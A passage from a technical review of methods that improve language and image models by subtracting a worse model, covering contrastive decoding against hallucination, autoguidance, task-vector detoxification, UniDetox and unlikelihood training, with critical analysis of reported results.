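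A larger gap in size between the two models gave better text, up to a point. When Li and colleagues used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, as the amateur, the MAUVE score was only 0.73. They concluded that a trigram model's mistakes are too crude to reveal the mistakes a large model makes. Subtracting a small summarisation model also made summaries worse, because the small model already preferred good summaries and the subtraction penalised them.

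### Subtracting a model trained on false statements

Subtracting a smaller model can make a larger one less truthful, even though the smaller model knows less. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who devised negative preference optimization) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA's strictest measure, MC1, is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than every false one. Subtracting Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered MC1 from 37.7 to 33.7 for the 70B version and from 37.8 to 28.2 for the 13B version.

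Their alternative, induce-then-contrast decoding, fine-tunes a model on false statements and subtracts that. They had ChatGPT turn true sentences into false ones by changing a detail, so that "ACL 2024 will be held in Bangkok" might become "ACL 2024 will be held in Singapore". The false sentence has the same grammar and style as the true one, which should confine the contrast to the facts. For TruthfulQA they used 10,000 false answers from an existing dataset. The next token comes from

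$$\text{softmax}\big(k \log p(v) - \log p^-(v)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original model, $p^-$ is the model trained on falsehoods, and $k$ is a positive number that sets how much the original prediction counts. The plausibility constraint applies first. (The printed version of the constraint compares logits, while the explanation beside it refers to probabilities. These are different rules, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities alone but changes which logits pass.)

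The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. MC2 is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers, and MC3 is the share of true answers that rank above every false one.

| Model subtracted | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| The same chat model with a misleading prompt | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| Llama-2-7B before chat training | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on false answers | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

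Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their bad model from the base model, not from the chat model it corrects. Subtracting the base model with no training on falsehoods (third row) already gives nearly half of the MC1 gain in the fourth row. That part of the gain comes from amplifying whatever chat training changed, as in Bach and colleagues' defence against prefill attacks, not from induced hallucinations.

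TruthfulQA's multiple-choice measures only test how a model ranks prewritten answers. To evaluate free writing, Zhang and colleagues used FActScore, which splits generated biographies into single claims and checks each against a reference source. They trained the bad model on 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had falsified. Subtracting this model raised the share of correct claims from 63.8% to 66.3%, slightly above the 64.4% of Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model ten times larger. The smaller model answered about 37% of requests with or without the subtraction, so its scores cover only the biographies it wrote. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell slightly, from 46.4% to 46.0%.

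### Inducing hallucinations without false training data

Fine-tuning a bad model for each use is laborious. *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the original model hallucinate by interfering with its attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier token influences the current prediction. It first ranks the heads by how much they matter for the task, measured by how sensitive the model's loss is to each head on questions paired with right and wrong answers. In the top-ranked heads, it then replaces the learned attention with a flat average, so that the tenth token in a text draws equally on all ten tokens so far. The damaged copy still writes fluently but is no longer good at picking out what is relevant. *HICD* subtracts this copy's predictions using the anti-expert-only rule from DExperts.

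The method works best when the answer depends on a passage the model has just read. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, the accuracy of LLaMA-7B rose from 77.6% to 84.2%. Other ways of inducing hallucination gave smaller gains on the same test:

| How the bad version arises | HellaSwag accuracy | TruthfulQA MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 77.6 | 23.6 |
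| Prompt that asks for fabricated information | 80.3 | 28.0 |
| Uninformative tokens placed before the text | 79.7 | 28.5 |
| Selected heads switched off | 80.4 | 25.1 |
| Selected heads given flat attention (HICD) | 84.2 | 25.5 |

On TruthfulQA, which tests stored knowledge, the results were mixed. A simple prompt beat HICD on MC1, but HICD scored 53.7 on MC2 against the prompt's 43.6. On Llama-2-7B, HICD lowered MC1 from 28.5 to 24.0 but raised MC2 from 43.3 to 51.3. Flattening attention damages a model's use of context, so it makes sense that the contrast helps more reliably on tasks that depend on context than on those that depend on stored facts.

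HICD chooses heads using labelled answers from the task at hand, so its gains might not carry over to other tasks. When Jiang and colleagues applied heads chosen on seven other tasks to HellaSwag, accuracy was between 80.4% and 83.4%, so much of the gain did carry over. When the model had to follow a supplied document, a simpler method called context-aware decoding, which subtracts the same model's predictions without the document, did almost as well as HICD. On questions whose documents contradict well-known facts, it raised LLaMA-7B's score from 56.3 to 68.2, while HICD raised it to 69.6.

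The most recent successor to induce-then-contrast decoding goes back to fine-tuning. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, object that a model trained on a fixed set of false answers learns only those kinds of error. They train their bad model on correct sentences, with the position of the factual answer marked in each. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t) + (1-a)\sum_{t \in N} \log p(y_t)$$

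where $y_t$ is the correct token at position $t$, $N$ is the set of marked positions, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. At the marked positions the two sums combine to $-a \log p(y_t)$. With $a = 0.05$, a token of the answer counts one twentieth as much as any other token. The model thus learns to write the sentence but gets almost no training on the fact. A change to the attention also stops later tokens from drawing on the marked answer.

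Guo and colleagues describe this loss as penalising correct tokens, but the printed formula never penalises them, because $a$ can't be negative. When they tested different values of $a$, the average of the three TruthfulQA measures rose from 49.8 at $a = 0$ to a peak of 53.2 at $a = 0.05$, then fell to 50.4 at $a = 0.20$. They attribute the fall to the bad model becoming incoherent. But under the printed formula, a higher $a$ makes the bad model more accurate, and subtracting an accurate model would also lower the score.

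On either reading, nobody trained the model at $a = 0$ to state falsehoods, and Guo and colleagues describe it as an ordinary language model. Yet subtracting it raised the average from 40.1 to 49.8, about three quarters of the full gain. This result and the base-model row in the earlier table suggest that much of the improvement on TruthfulQA comes from contrasting a chat model with a less polished related model, regardless of what the related model has learned about false statements.

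DHI's lead over its predecessor, induce-then-contrast decoding, is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues list an MC1 of 41.9 for DHI and 40.5 for the earlier method, but Zhang and colleagues had reported 46.3 for the earlier method with the same pair of models. With Zhang and colleagues' figures, DHI is behind on MC1, and its lead in the average shrinks from 2.7 points to about 1. On the biographies, DHI reached 68.1%, compared with 66.3% for the earlier method, and answered slightly more requests.

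### Which bad model works

The clearest test of what makes a bad model useful comes from image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, run a good model and a worse one side by side and move each prediction away from the worse one:

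$$D_w = D_{\text{good}} + (w-1)\,(D_{\text{good}} - D_{\text{bad}})$$

Each $D$ is a model's prediction of the clean image. At $w = 1$ the bad model has no effect, and a higher $w$ moves the result further from the bad model's prediction. This method is called autoguidance.

They explain that training heavily penalizes a diffusion model for leaving out any training image, so the model spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken images from thinly covered regions. A weaker version of the same model spreads its probability even more widely in the same places, so the difference between the two predictions points back towards realistic images.

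To test this, Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged a good model so that they could compare any repair with the original. They scored images by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and the undamaged model scored 2.56. In the first test, they applied dropout, randomly switching off 5% of the main model's units and 10% of the bad model's. In the second, they made the input images noisier than they should be, by 10% for the main model and 20% for the bad one.

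| Damage to both models | Main model alone | Bad model alone | Main model guided by the bad one | Best $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| Extra input noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 | 2.00 |

When a model was damaged by dropout or by noise, guidance by a model with more of the same damage repaired it completely. When one model had dropout and the other had noise, guidance gave no improvement, and the best setting was $w = 1$, which ignores the bad model.

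A simplified calculation gives the same pattern. Let $e$ be the main model's error, and suppose that the bad model makes the same error $m$ times over. The error of the combination is then

$$e + (w-1)(e - m e) = e\,\big[1 - (w-1)(m-1)\big]$$

If the bad model's error is twice as large, $m = 2$ and the error vanishes at $w = 2$, close to the best settings in the table. If the bad model's error $e'$ is unrelated to $e$, the combined error is $we - (w-1)e'$. Its mean square is $w^2$ times the mean square of $e$ plus $(w-1)^2$ times the mean square of $e'$. This sum grows as $w$ rises above 1, so subtracting the bad model makes the error larger on average.

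Real models have no such artificial damage, but they are all somewhat too small and undertrained. Guiding the undamaged model with a smaller one that had a sixteenth of the training lowered FID from 2.56 to 1.34. A guiding model that was only undertrained gave 1.51, and one that was only smaller gave 2.13, so most of the benefit came from the undertraining. Several other bad models did not help, including one trained on less data and artificially damaged copies of the main model.

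Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, tried to avoid training a second model by using the main one with dropout switched on as the weaker model. They argued that the main model with some units missing must have the same faults as the full model. The FID was 2.57, no better than without guidance, and a related measure that uses a different image-recognition network worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. Gu and Hou present this as a promising baseline, but it fits better with the finding of Karras and colleagues that artificial damage doesn't reproduce an undamaged model's real weaknesses.

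The same principle fits what Li and colleagues saw in text. A smaller model from the expert's family makes the expert's mistakes more often, while a trigram model makes different ones. The principle also raises a doubt about induce-then-contrast decoding, because ChatGPT invented the falsehoods in those biographies and Llama-2 may not produce the same ones by itself.

### The 2026 critique

Researchers have widely applied contrastive decoding to multimodal models, which take an image and text as input and often describe objects that are not in the image. The bad model is usually the same model with a corrupted input. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines three such methods. Visual contrastive decoding adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding puts a misleading instruction in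 the prompt. Self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the image that the model attended to least. All three use the rule $2z - z^-$, where $z$ and $z^-$ are the logits with the normal and the corrupted input.

Bendre and colleagues' main test used 9,000 questions about whether an object is in an image, half of them about absent objects. Here, the subtraction adds a single number to the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". It is meant to push wrong "yes" answers towards "no" and leave right ones alone. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" gets a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the push doesn't distinguish hallucinated "yes" answers from correct ones.

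| Method | AUC | Average push on wrong "yes" answers | Average push on right "yes" answers | Accuracy | Accuracy with the average push as a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| Misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| Least-attended image parts | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.89% | 86.43% |

The noisy-image method pushed 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". The misleading instruction pushed towards "no", but only by 0.17, which rarely changes an answer because the typical gap between the "yes" and "no" logits was 3.16.

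The first control rules out the possibility that the AUC was near random only because the test was too insensitive. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the object was present. Bendre and colleagues used its estimates to build an artificial push that does single out hallucinations, and this push got an AUC of about 0.89 on the same test. They then added progressively weaker versions of it to each method's own push, and the test could still detect the selective part when it was 9 to 24 times smaller than the method's average push.

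In the second control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with one constant for all questions. A constant contains no information about any image, yet the best one reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token, and 85.89% for the best of the three methods. The model answers "yes" only 41% of the time when the correct rate is half, so almost any general push towards "yes" helps. They chose the best constant on the test questions themselves, which inflates its accuracy. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison because it uses each method's own average push as the constant. Two of the three methods became more accurate when the push no longer varied from question to question.

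For written descriptions, they used 500 images and counted how often a caption mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image. Published comparisons usually compare contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling. But contrastive decoding also includes the plausibility constraint, which removes unlikely tokens by itself, so they tested the constraint without a bad model.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
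|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Noisy image | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Least-attended image parts | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best on all three models. On the two newer ones, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, adding a bad model to the constraint made the captions less accurate.

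A last control kept the constraint but replaced the subtraction with random Gaussian noise of the same average size and spread. When noise replaced the noisy-image contrast, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. When noise replaced the contrast with least-attended parts, the share barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.5%.

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the subtraction contains no signal about hallucination. Their evidence is strong for the noisy-image method but weaker for self-introspective decoding, where the AUC of 0.691 is well above chance. They discount this result because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the push. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were wrong, and with so few, even a moderate difference between the groups explains little of the variation. For captions, they count how often the method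 raises or lowers the logit of an absent object. Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the relevant test is whether real objects gain more than absent ones. Under self-introspective decoding they did, on average, on all three models, so the method seems to contain some information about hallucination. It beat greedy decoding by about 0.4 points on the yes/no questions, although applying its average push as a constant did better still, and it lost to greedy decoding on captions.

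### Fine-tuned bad models remain untested

According to the critique, corrupting the input is a poor way to create a bad model because the model's internal activity still carries information about whether the object is there, and subtraction cancels the information both sides share. The object's presence or absence could still be read from that activity fairly well with a noisy image, and almost as well as with the original input when the instruction was misleading.

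A model fine-tuned to hallucinate is a different case, because training can change its output for the same input. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) argues that image corruption can't target the particular tokens a multimodal model tends to hallucinate, so it trains a model to produce those tokens and subtracts that model instead. It reports fewer hallucinations on several datasets, but its analysis gives only a necessary condition for contrastive decoding to work. Bendre and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuned bad model, and their layer-by-layer analysis covers one model and one benchmark, so their results don't settle whether this approach works.

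Their objection about sampling doesn't apply to induce-then-contrast decoding. Zhang and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, so the rise from 63.8% to 66.3% on biographies can't come from a switch away from sampling. Their other objection does apply. A fair control would subtract a model fine-tuned equally long on true versions of the same statements. If that gave a similar gain, the gain would not depend on the falsehoods. The partial results on TruthfulQA from the base model and from DHI's weakest setting suggest that this control might give a good part of the gain.

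Some of the literature doesn't yet reflect these doubts. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey that appeared a month after the critique, still describes decoding methods as effective against hallucination and cites image corruption as a technique that works.

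## Task vectors: subtracting a toxic model's weights

DExperts and contrastive decoding must run the bad model for every token they generate. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtract from the model's weights instead. They fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text, measure how much each weight changes, and shift the original's weights in the opposite direction.

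### The procedure

Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the original weights and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ the weights of the copy after fine-tuning. The task vector $\tau$ and the edited model are

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - \lambda\,\tau$$

The vector has one entry for every weight. If fine-tuning raised some weight from 0.30 to 0.34, its entry is 0.04, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ that weight is 0.28 in the edited model. The edit itself involves no training.

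The developer chooses the scale $\lambda$ using held-out data, text kept apart from the training and final test sets. Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the largest one that raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles by no more than 0.5. The right scale varies a good deal between models. When Lu and colleagues applied the method to newer models, a $\lambda$ of 0.14 raised perplexity from 17 to 26 on OPT-6.7B, from 9 to 73 on LLaMA2-7B and from 11 to 276 on Falcon-7B.

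The edited model is the same size as the original and takes the same amount of compute to run, whereas DExperts has to run two or three models. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, name this as the advantage of combining weights over running several models side by side.

However, the developer needs the original model's weights to subtract a task vector, whereas DExperts needs only its token probabilities. The toxic model must also have the same architecture as the original, so a small anti-expert can't correct a large model this way. In all of Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, the two models also had the same starting weights. Lu and colleagues had to fine-tune a separate toxic copy of each of their four models, which took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor.

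### The GPT-2 experiment and its controls

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They sampled 1,000 texts from each model, starting each text with "I don't care if this is controversial" to invite toxic continuations. They used an automatic classifier, Detoxify, to identify the toxic ones.

| Model | Toxic generations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
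| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The random vector had the same magnitude as the task vector in each layer, and it changed nothing. This shows that not every change of that size makes the model less toxic.

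The model trained with gradient ascent stopped producing toxic text because it stopped producing language, so the toxicity figure means little without the perplexity beside it. The comparison also shows that subtracting a task vector differs from running the training in reverse, although the two start the same way. *Model Merging* (2026) proves that after one step of gradient descent on the whole training set, the task vector points along the negative gradient, so subtracting it at $\lambda = 1$ is the same as one step of ascent. After that, ascent computes a new gradient at every step and has no natural stopping point, while subtraction follows one straight line for a fixed distance. In tests on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues also got good results from ascent when they moved the weights only part of the way towards the ascended model.

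Using good examples alone, by fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, did worse than subtraction on both measures. However, the difference in toxicity was 18 toxic texts out of 1,000 versus 8, which is barely more than chance would produce. The drop from 48 toxic texts with the original model to 8 with subtraction is clearly more than chance would produce.

The method reduced toxicity less in smaller models. Toxic generations fell from 4.3% to 1.8% on GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% on GPT-2 Small. Subtracting the random vector from GPT-2 Small gave 3.2%, which is too close to 2.5% to tell apart with 1,000 samples.

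Ilharco and colleagues also found that, across their image tasks, subtraction removed less of an ability when fine-tuning had improved it less. They suggest that a small improvement gives a less clear direction to reverse. This matters for alignment because fine-tuning can't much strengthen a bad behaviour that a model already shows strongly, so subtracting the resulting task vector may not remove it well.

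Results on newer models are mixed. When Lu and colleagues limited how much perplexity could rise, subtraction left LLaMA2-7B as toxic as before. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, had more success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Subtracting a vector derived from a version fine-tuned to be evil lowered the model's evil score, as rated by another language model, from 95.4 to 8.6, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 67.6%. The unedited model scored 0 for evil in another of their tests, so the prompt most likely brought out the trait in this one.

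### Skills removed along with the toxicity

The task vector records everything the model learned from the toxic comments, including their language, style and subject matter. We can write it as $\tau = \tau_{\text{shared}} + \tau_{\text{unique}}$, where the first part also helps with other tasks and the second is specific to toxicity. Subtracting $\tau$ removes both parts, including the useful one. DExperts has the same problem when it runs without its expert.

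Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, take the shared part out first. In each layer, the task vector is a matrix $W$ of weight changes, and these changes can move the layer's output only in certain directions. A projection matrix $P$ keeps whatever lies along those directions and removes whatever is at right angles to them. Applying the projections of two task vectors in turn leaves a direction unchanged if both vectors act on it, and shrinks it otherwise. The factor by which it shrinks is the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of directions. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if the factor is above 0.85, which for two vectors means an angle of less than about 23 degrees. Then

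$$W_{\text{unique}} = W - P_{\text{shared}}\,W$$

and they subtract only $W_{\text{unique}}$.

They made two toxic vectors for Llama-2-7B, one from ToxiGen and one from RealToxicityPrompts. They compared these with seven other fine-tuned versions of the model, trained on material such as physics texts and general instructions. In the table, lower scores on the two toxicity measures and higher accuracy on the four control tasks are better. Cells with two figures show one for each toxic vector.

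| Test | Llama-2-7B | Whole vector subtracted | Unique part subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on ToxiGen | 79.1 | 73.1 | 32.1 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 51.4 | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 / 14.5 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 39.0 | 30.1 | 37.8 / 36.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.7 | 37.8 | 39.5 / 39.7 |
| Questions in many languages (TydiQA) | 48.1 | 43.4 | 44.4 / 48.1 |

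Subtracting the whole vector lowered average accuracy on the four control tasks from 35.9% to 31.5%, while subtracting only the unique part lowered it to 34.2% or 34.7%. Subtracting only the unique part also reduced toxicity much more, probably because a developer can subtract it more strongly before other abilities suffer. Damirchi and colleagues describe the ToxiGen result as a 47% reduction, but toxicity fell by 47 percentage points, which is a 59% reduction.

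Subtracting the whole vector lowered the reasoning score by nine points but did not lower the mathematics score. Subtraction also affected an image model unevenly in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), lowering its score by 4.2 points on one general recognition test and 0.6 on another. A single control, such as perplexity on Wikipedia articles, can easily miss such losses.

The shared part depends on which other models are in the comparison. Control-task accuracy held up best when Damirchi and colleagues used all their models and worst when they used only two. An ability that none of the comparison models acquired in fine-tuning stays in the "unique" part, and the edit removes it along with the toxicity. The ability to handle African-American English could well be one example, since toxic comments contain more of it than physics texts do, but Damirchi and colleagues didn't test this.

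Another solution follows DExperts more closely by adding a good model. *Training-Free Task Vectors* tests contrastive weight steering, which fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracts the difference between their weights. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered the evil score to 1.6, compared with 8.6 for the plain task vector, without reducing accuracy on mathematics. For hallucination, it lowered the score from 97.5 to 3.3, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. Using a second copy cancels only the changes that both copies share, so here they must have differed in something that mathematics depends on. Perin and colleagues' own method builds the weight change from directions in the network's activity, without a fine-tuned bad model. It lowered the hallucination score to 1.9 with no loss in mathematics.

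### A test on robot skills

The clearest measurements of collateral damage come from robotics. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a model that controls a simulated robot arm and subtracted the task vector of one skill at a time, such as opening a drawer. For five of the ten skills, this removed the skill and left the others working to some extent. Three skills resisted removal, and subtracting either of the remaining two also removed every other skill.

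They then tuned the scale for each of the five skills that disappeared and tested the edited models from new starting positions. Each target skill failed in all 20 attempts. The nine other skills kept 52% of their original success rate on average, ranging from 78% after one edit to 4% after another. Removing several skills at once did more damage, and with three or more removed, the robot could do nothing.

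The cosine between task vectors, a simple measure of their overlap, didn't predict the damage. It is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, and its average between skills' vectors was between 0.013 and 0.014 in all four sets of tasks that Wang and colleagues compared, yet the damage differed greatly from set to set. A shared component could still explain the damage, because two vectors can act on many of the same directions and have a cosine near zero. But a developer can't use the cosine to check whether an edit is safe.

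Wang and colleagues also tested whether the skill was gone or only suppressed. They retrained the edited model on the skill it had lost and, for comparison, trained a model that had never learned it. After 250 training steps, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and the other model in none. The test covers one skill and one training run, but it suggests that most of what the robot had learned was still in the weights.

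### UniDetox: turning the subtraction into training text

UniDetox, which trains models on text that GPT-2 XL writes, connects task vectors with contrastive decoding. Lu and colleagues generate that text using the contrastive-decoding score, with a copy of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on hate speech as the amateur. The score of a text $x$ is

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

The plausibility constraint applies here too. They generate 640 texts of up to 256 tokens.

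They argue that fine-tuning on these texts resembles subtracting the toxic vector. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of $\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$, the direction in which a small change to the weights would make $x$ more likely fastest. The toxic model's weights are $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau$. If $\tau$ is small, a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the log-probability as a straight line near the original weights, gives

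$$\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{base}}(x) + \tau \cdot g(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(x) \approx -\tau \cdot g(x)$$

The dot product $-\tau \cdot g(x)$ is large when $g(x)$ points away from toxicity. One step of fine-tuning on $x$ changes the weights to $\theta_{\text{base}} + \eta\, g(x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Texts with high scores are therefore the ones whose training steps move the model furthest against the toxic vector. (The paper's appendix prints the last formula with the opposite sign, but the version in its main text is correct.)

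Under the same approximation, moving the weights by $-\lambda\tau$ changes the logits from $z$ to about $z - \lambda(z^- - z)$, which equals $(1+\lambda)z - \lambda z^-$. This is the anti-expert-only rule of DExperts, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$.

### Where the approximation breaks

If the approximation held, the best $\lambda$ for a model would be close to its best $\alpha$. Lu and colleagues tuned both under the same limit on perplexity. The best $\alpha$ was 1.8 for OPT-6.7B, 1.5 for Falcon-7B and 1.5 for LLaMA2-7B, while the best $\lambda$ was 0.14, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively. On these models, the linear approximation stops being accurate after a small fraction of the toxic vector's length. The gap was narrower on GPT-2 XL, the model whose toxic vector UniDetox relies on, where the best $\alpha$ was 0.1 and the best $\lambda$ was 0.04.

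A text can also have a large dot product even if training on it doesn't move the model directly away from toxicity. Suppose a model has two weights and the toxic vector is (1, 0). A text whose gradient is (−1, 5) scores 1, but training on it moves the model mostly sideways. Across many texts, these sideways movements may cancel unless the texts have something else in common.

The argument covers only one plain gradient step. In practice, Lu and colleagues trained for 3,000 to 5,000 steps, or about 38 to 62 passes over the 640 texts. They used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each weight. The argument also doesn't explain why text from GPT-2 XL works on LLaMA2-7B, whose weights don't correspond to GPT-2's. For this, Lu and colleagues point to earlier work on images, in which training data distilled from one model also worked for others.

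In their results, UniDetox works much better than the subtraction itself, which is another reason to doubt that it is mainly an approximate subtraction. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, as scored by Perspective API.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
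| Trained on ordinary GPT-2 text | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| UniDetox, same learning rate | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| UniDetox, five times the learning rate | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Ordinary GPT-2 text, generated without any toxic model, reduced toxicity on three of the four models. At the same learning rate, UniDetox's contrast with the toxic model reduced it by a further 6 to 13 points. UniDetox's best results came at a higher learning rate, at which Lu and colleagues didn't test ordinary text.

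UniDetox may work partly by shifting models towards newspaper prose. The most distinctive words in its texts include "mr", "said", "monday" and "declined", which suggests newspaper reports. Training a model on hate speech makes it less likely to produce such prose, so the contrast with that model favours newspaper prose. After training, GPT-2 XL continued one provocative prompt by attributing the sentiment to a new study. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, UniDetox at the lower learning rate raised the share of prompts with toxic continuations from 0.39 to 0.44 by Detoxify's scores and lowered MMLU accuracy from 43.4% to 34.6%.

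A later paper, *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests the toxic model's contribution more cleanly. It subtracts a toxic model's logits while another model rewrites hate speech into harmless text with a similar meaning, then trains other models on the result. Before this training, GPT-2 XL gave a toxic continuation for 54% of prompts. When a 3-billion-weight model did the rewriting, training on text rewritten with a prompt alone lowered this to 48%, and adding the subtraction lowered it to 26%, so most of the improvement came from the toxic model. The subtraction made almost no difference with a 7-billion-weight rewriter.

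## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of listed words

Unlikelihood training penalises a model for giving probability to listed tokens that would be wrong at each point in a text. Unlike task vectors and contrastive decoding, it doesn't need a second version of the model that behaves badly. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop language models from repeating themselves. Other researchers have since used it against contradictions, toxic text and careless reasoning. In several versions, the listed tokens come from the model's own output.

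### The loss

At position $t$ of a training text, let $x_t$ be the correct next token and $C_t$ the set of unwanted tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability near zero adds almost nothing. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.99 it adds 4.6.

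In the token-level form, the model trains on human-written text, and $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. If the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", the unwanted tokens are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". Nobody has to label the data, but the data doesn't include the repetitive text that the model generates.

The sequence-level form fixes this. The model reads 50 tokens of human text and writes 100 more. If a token in its output is part of a sequence that already appeared in that output, training lowers the token's probability at that position. Only this penalty applies, because the model's own text has no correct answer to learn from. Training randomly mixes these steps with ordinary ones.

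### Where the lost probability goes

The gradient shows how one training step changes each token's logit. Take $\alpha = 1$ and a single unwanted token with probability $q$. The push on its logit is $-2q$. For any other token with probability $p$, the push is

$$-p\left(1 - \frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

and the correct token gets an extra $+1$. The table applies this to a correct token with probability 0.05 and an unrelated one with probability 0.02.

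| Probability of the unwanted token | Push on it | Push on the correct token | Push on the unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.96 | −0.018 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | +1.03 | +0.010 |
| 0.9 | −1.8 | +1.40 | +0.160 |

The usual loss pushes the unrelated token's logit down by $p$, and the penalty pushes it up by $p$ times $q/(1-q)$. The two cancel at $q = 0.5$. At $q = 0.6$ the upward push is one and a half times the downward one, so the logit rises.

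The penalty contains no information about what should replace the unwanted token. It pushes up the other tokens in proportion to their current probability, so the most probable alternative gains the most. If the unwanted token is an insult, that alternative may well be another insult. In the token-level form, the correct token gets a much stronger push, which limits the problem. The sequence-level form has no correct token, so the most probable alternatives still gain the most. This pattern is related to what researchers on preference training call the squeezing effect.

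### The repetition experiments

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages it had not seen. They generated the continuations with both greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable. They then counted the duplicate four-word sequences in each continuation.

| Training | Duplicates, greedy decoding | Duplicates, beam search | Perplexity |
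|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

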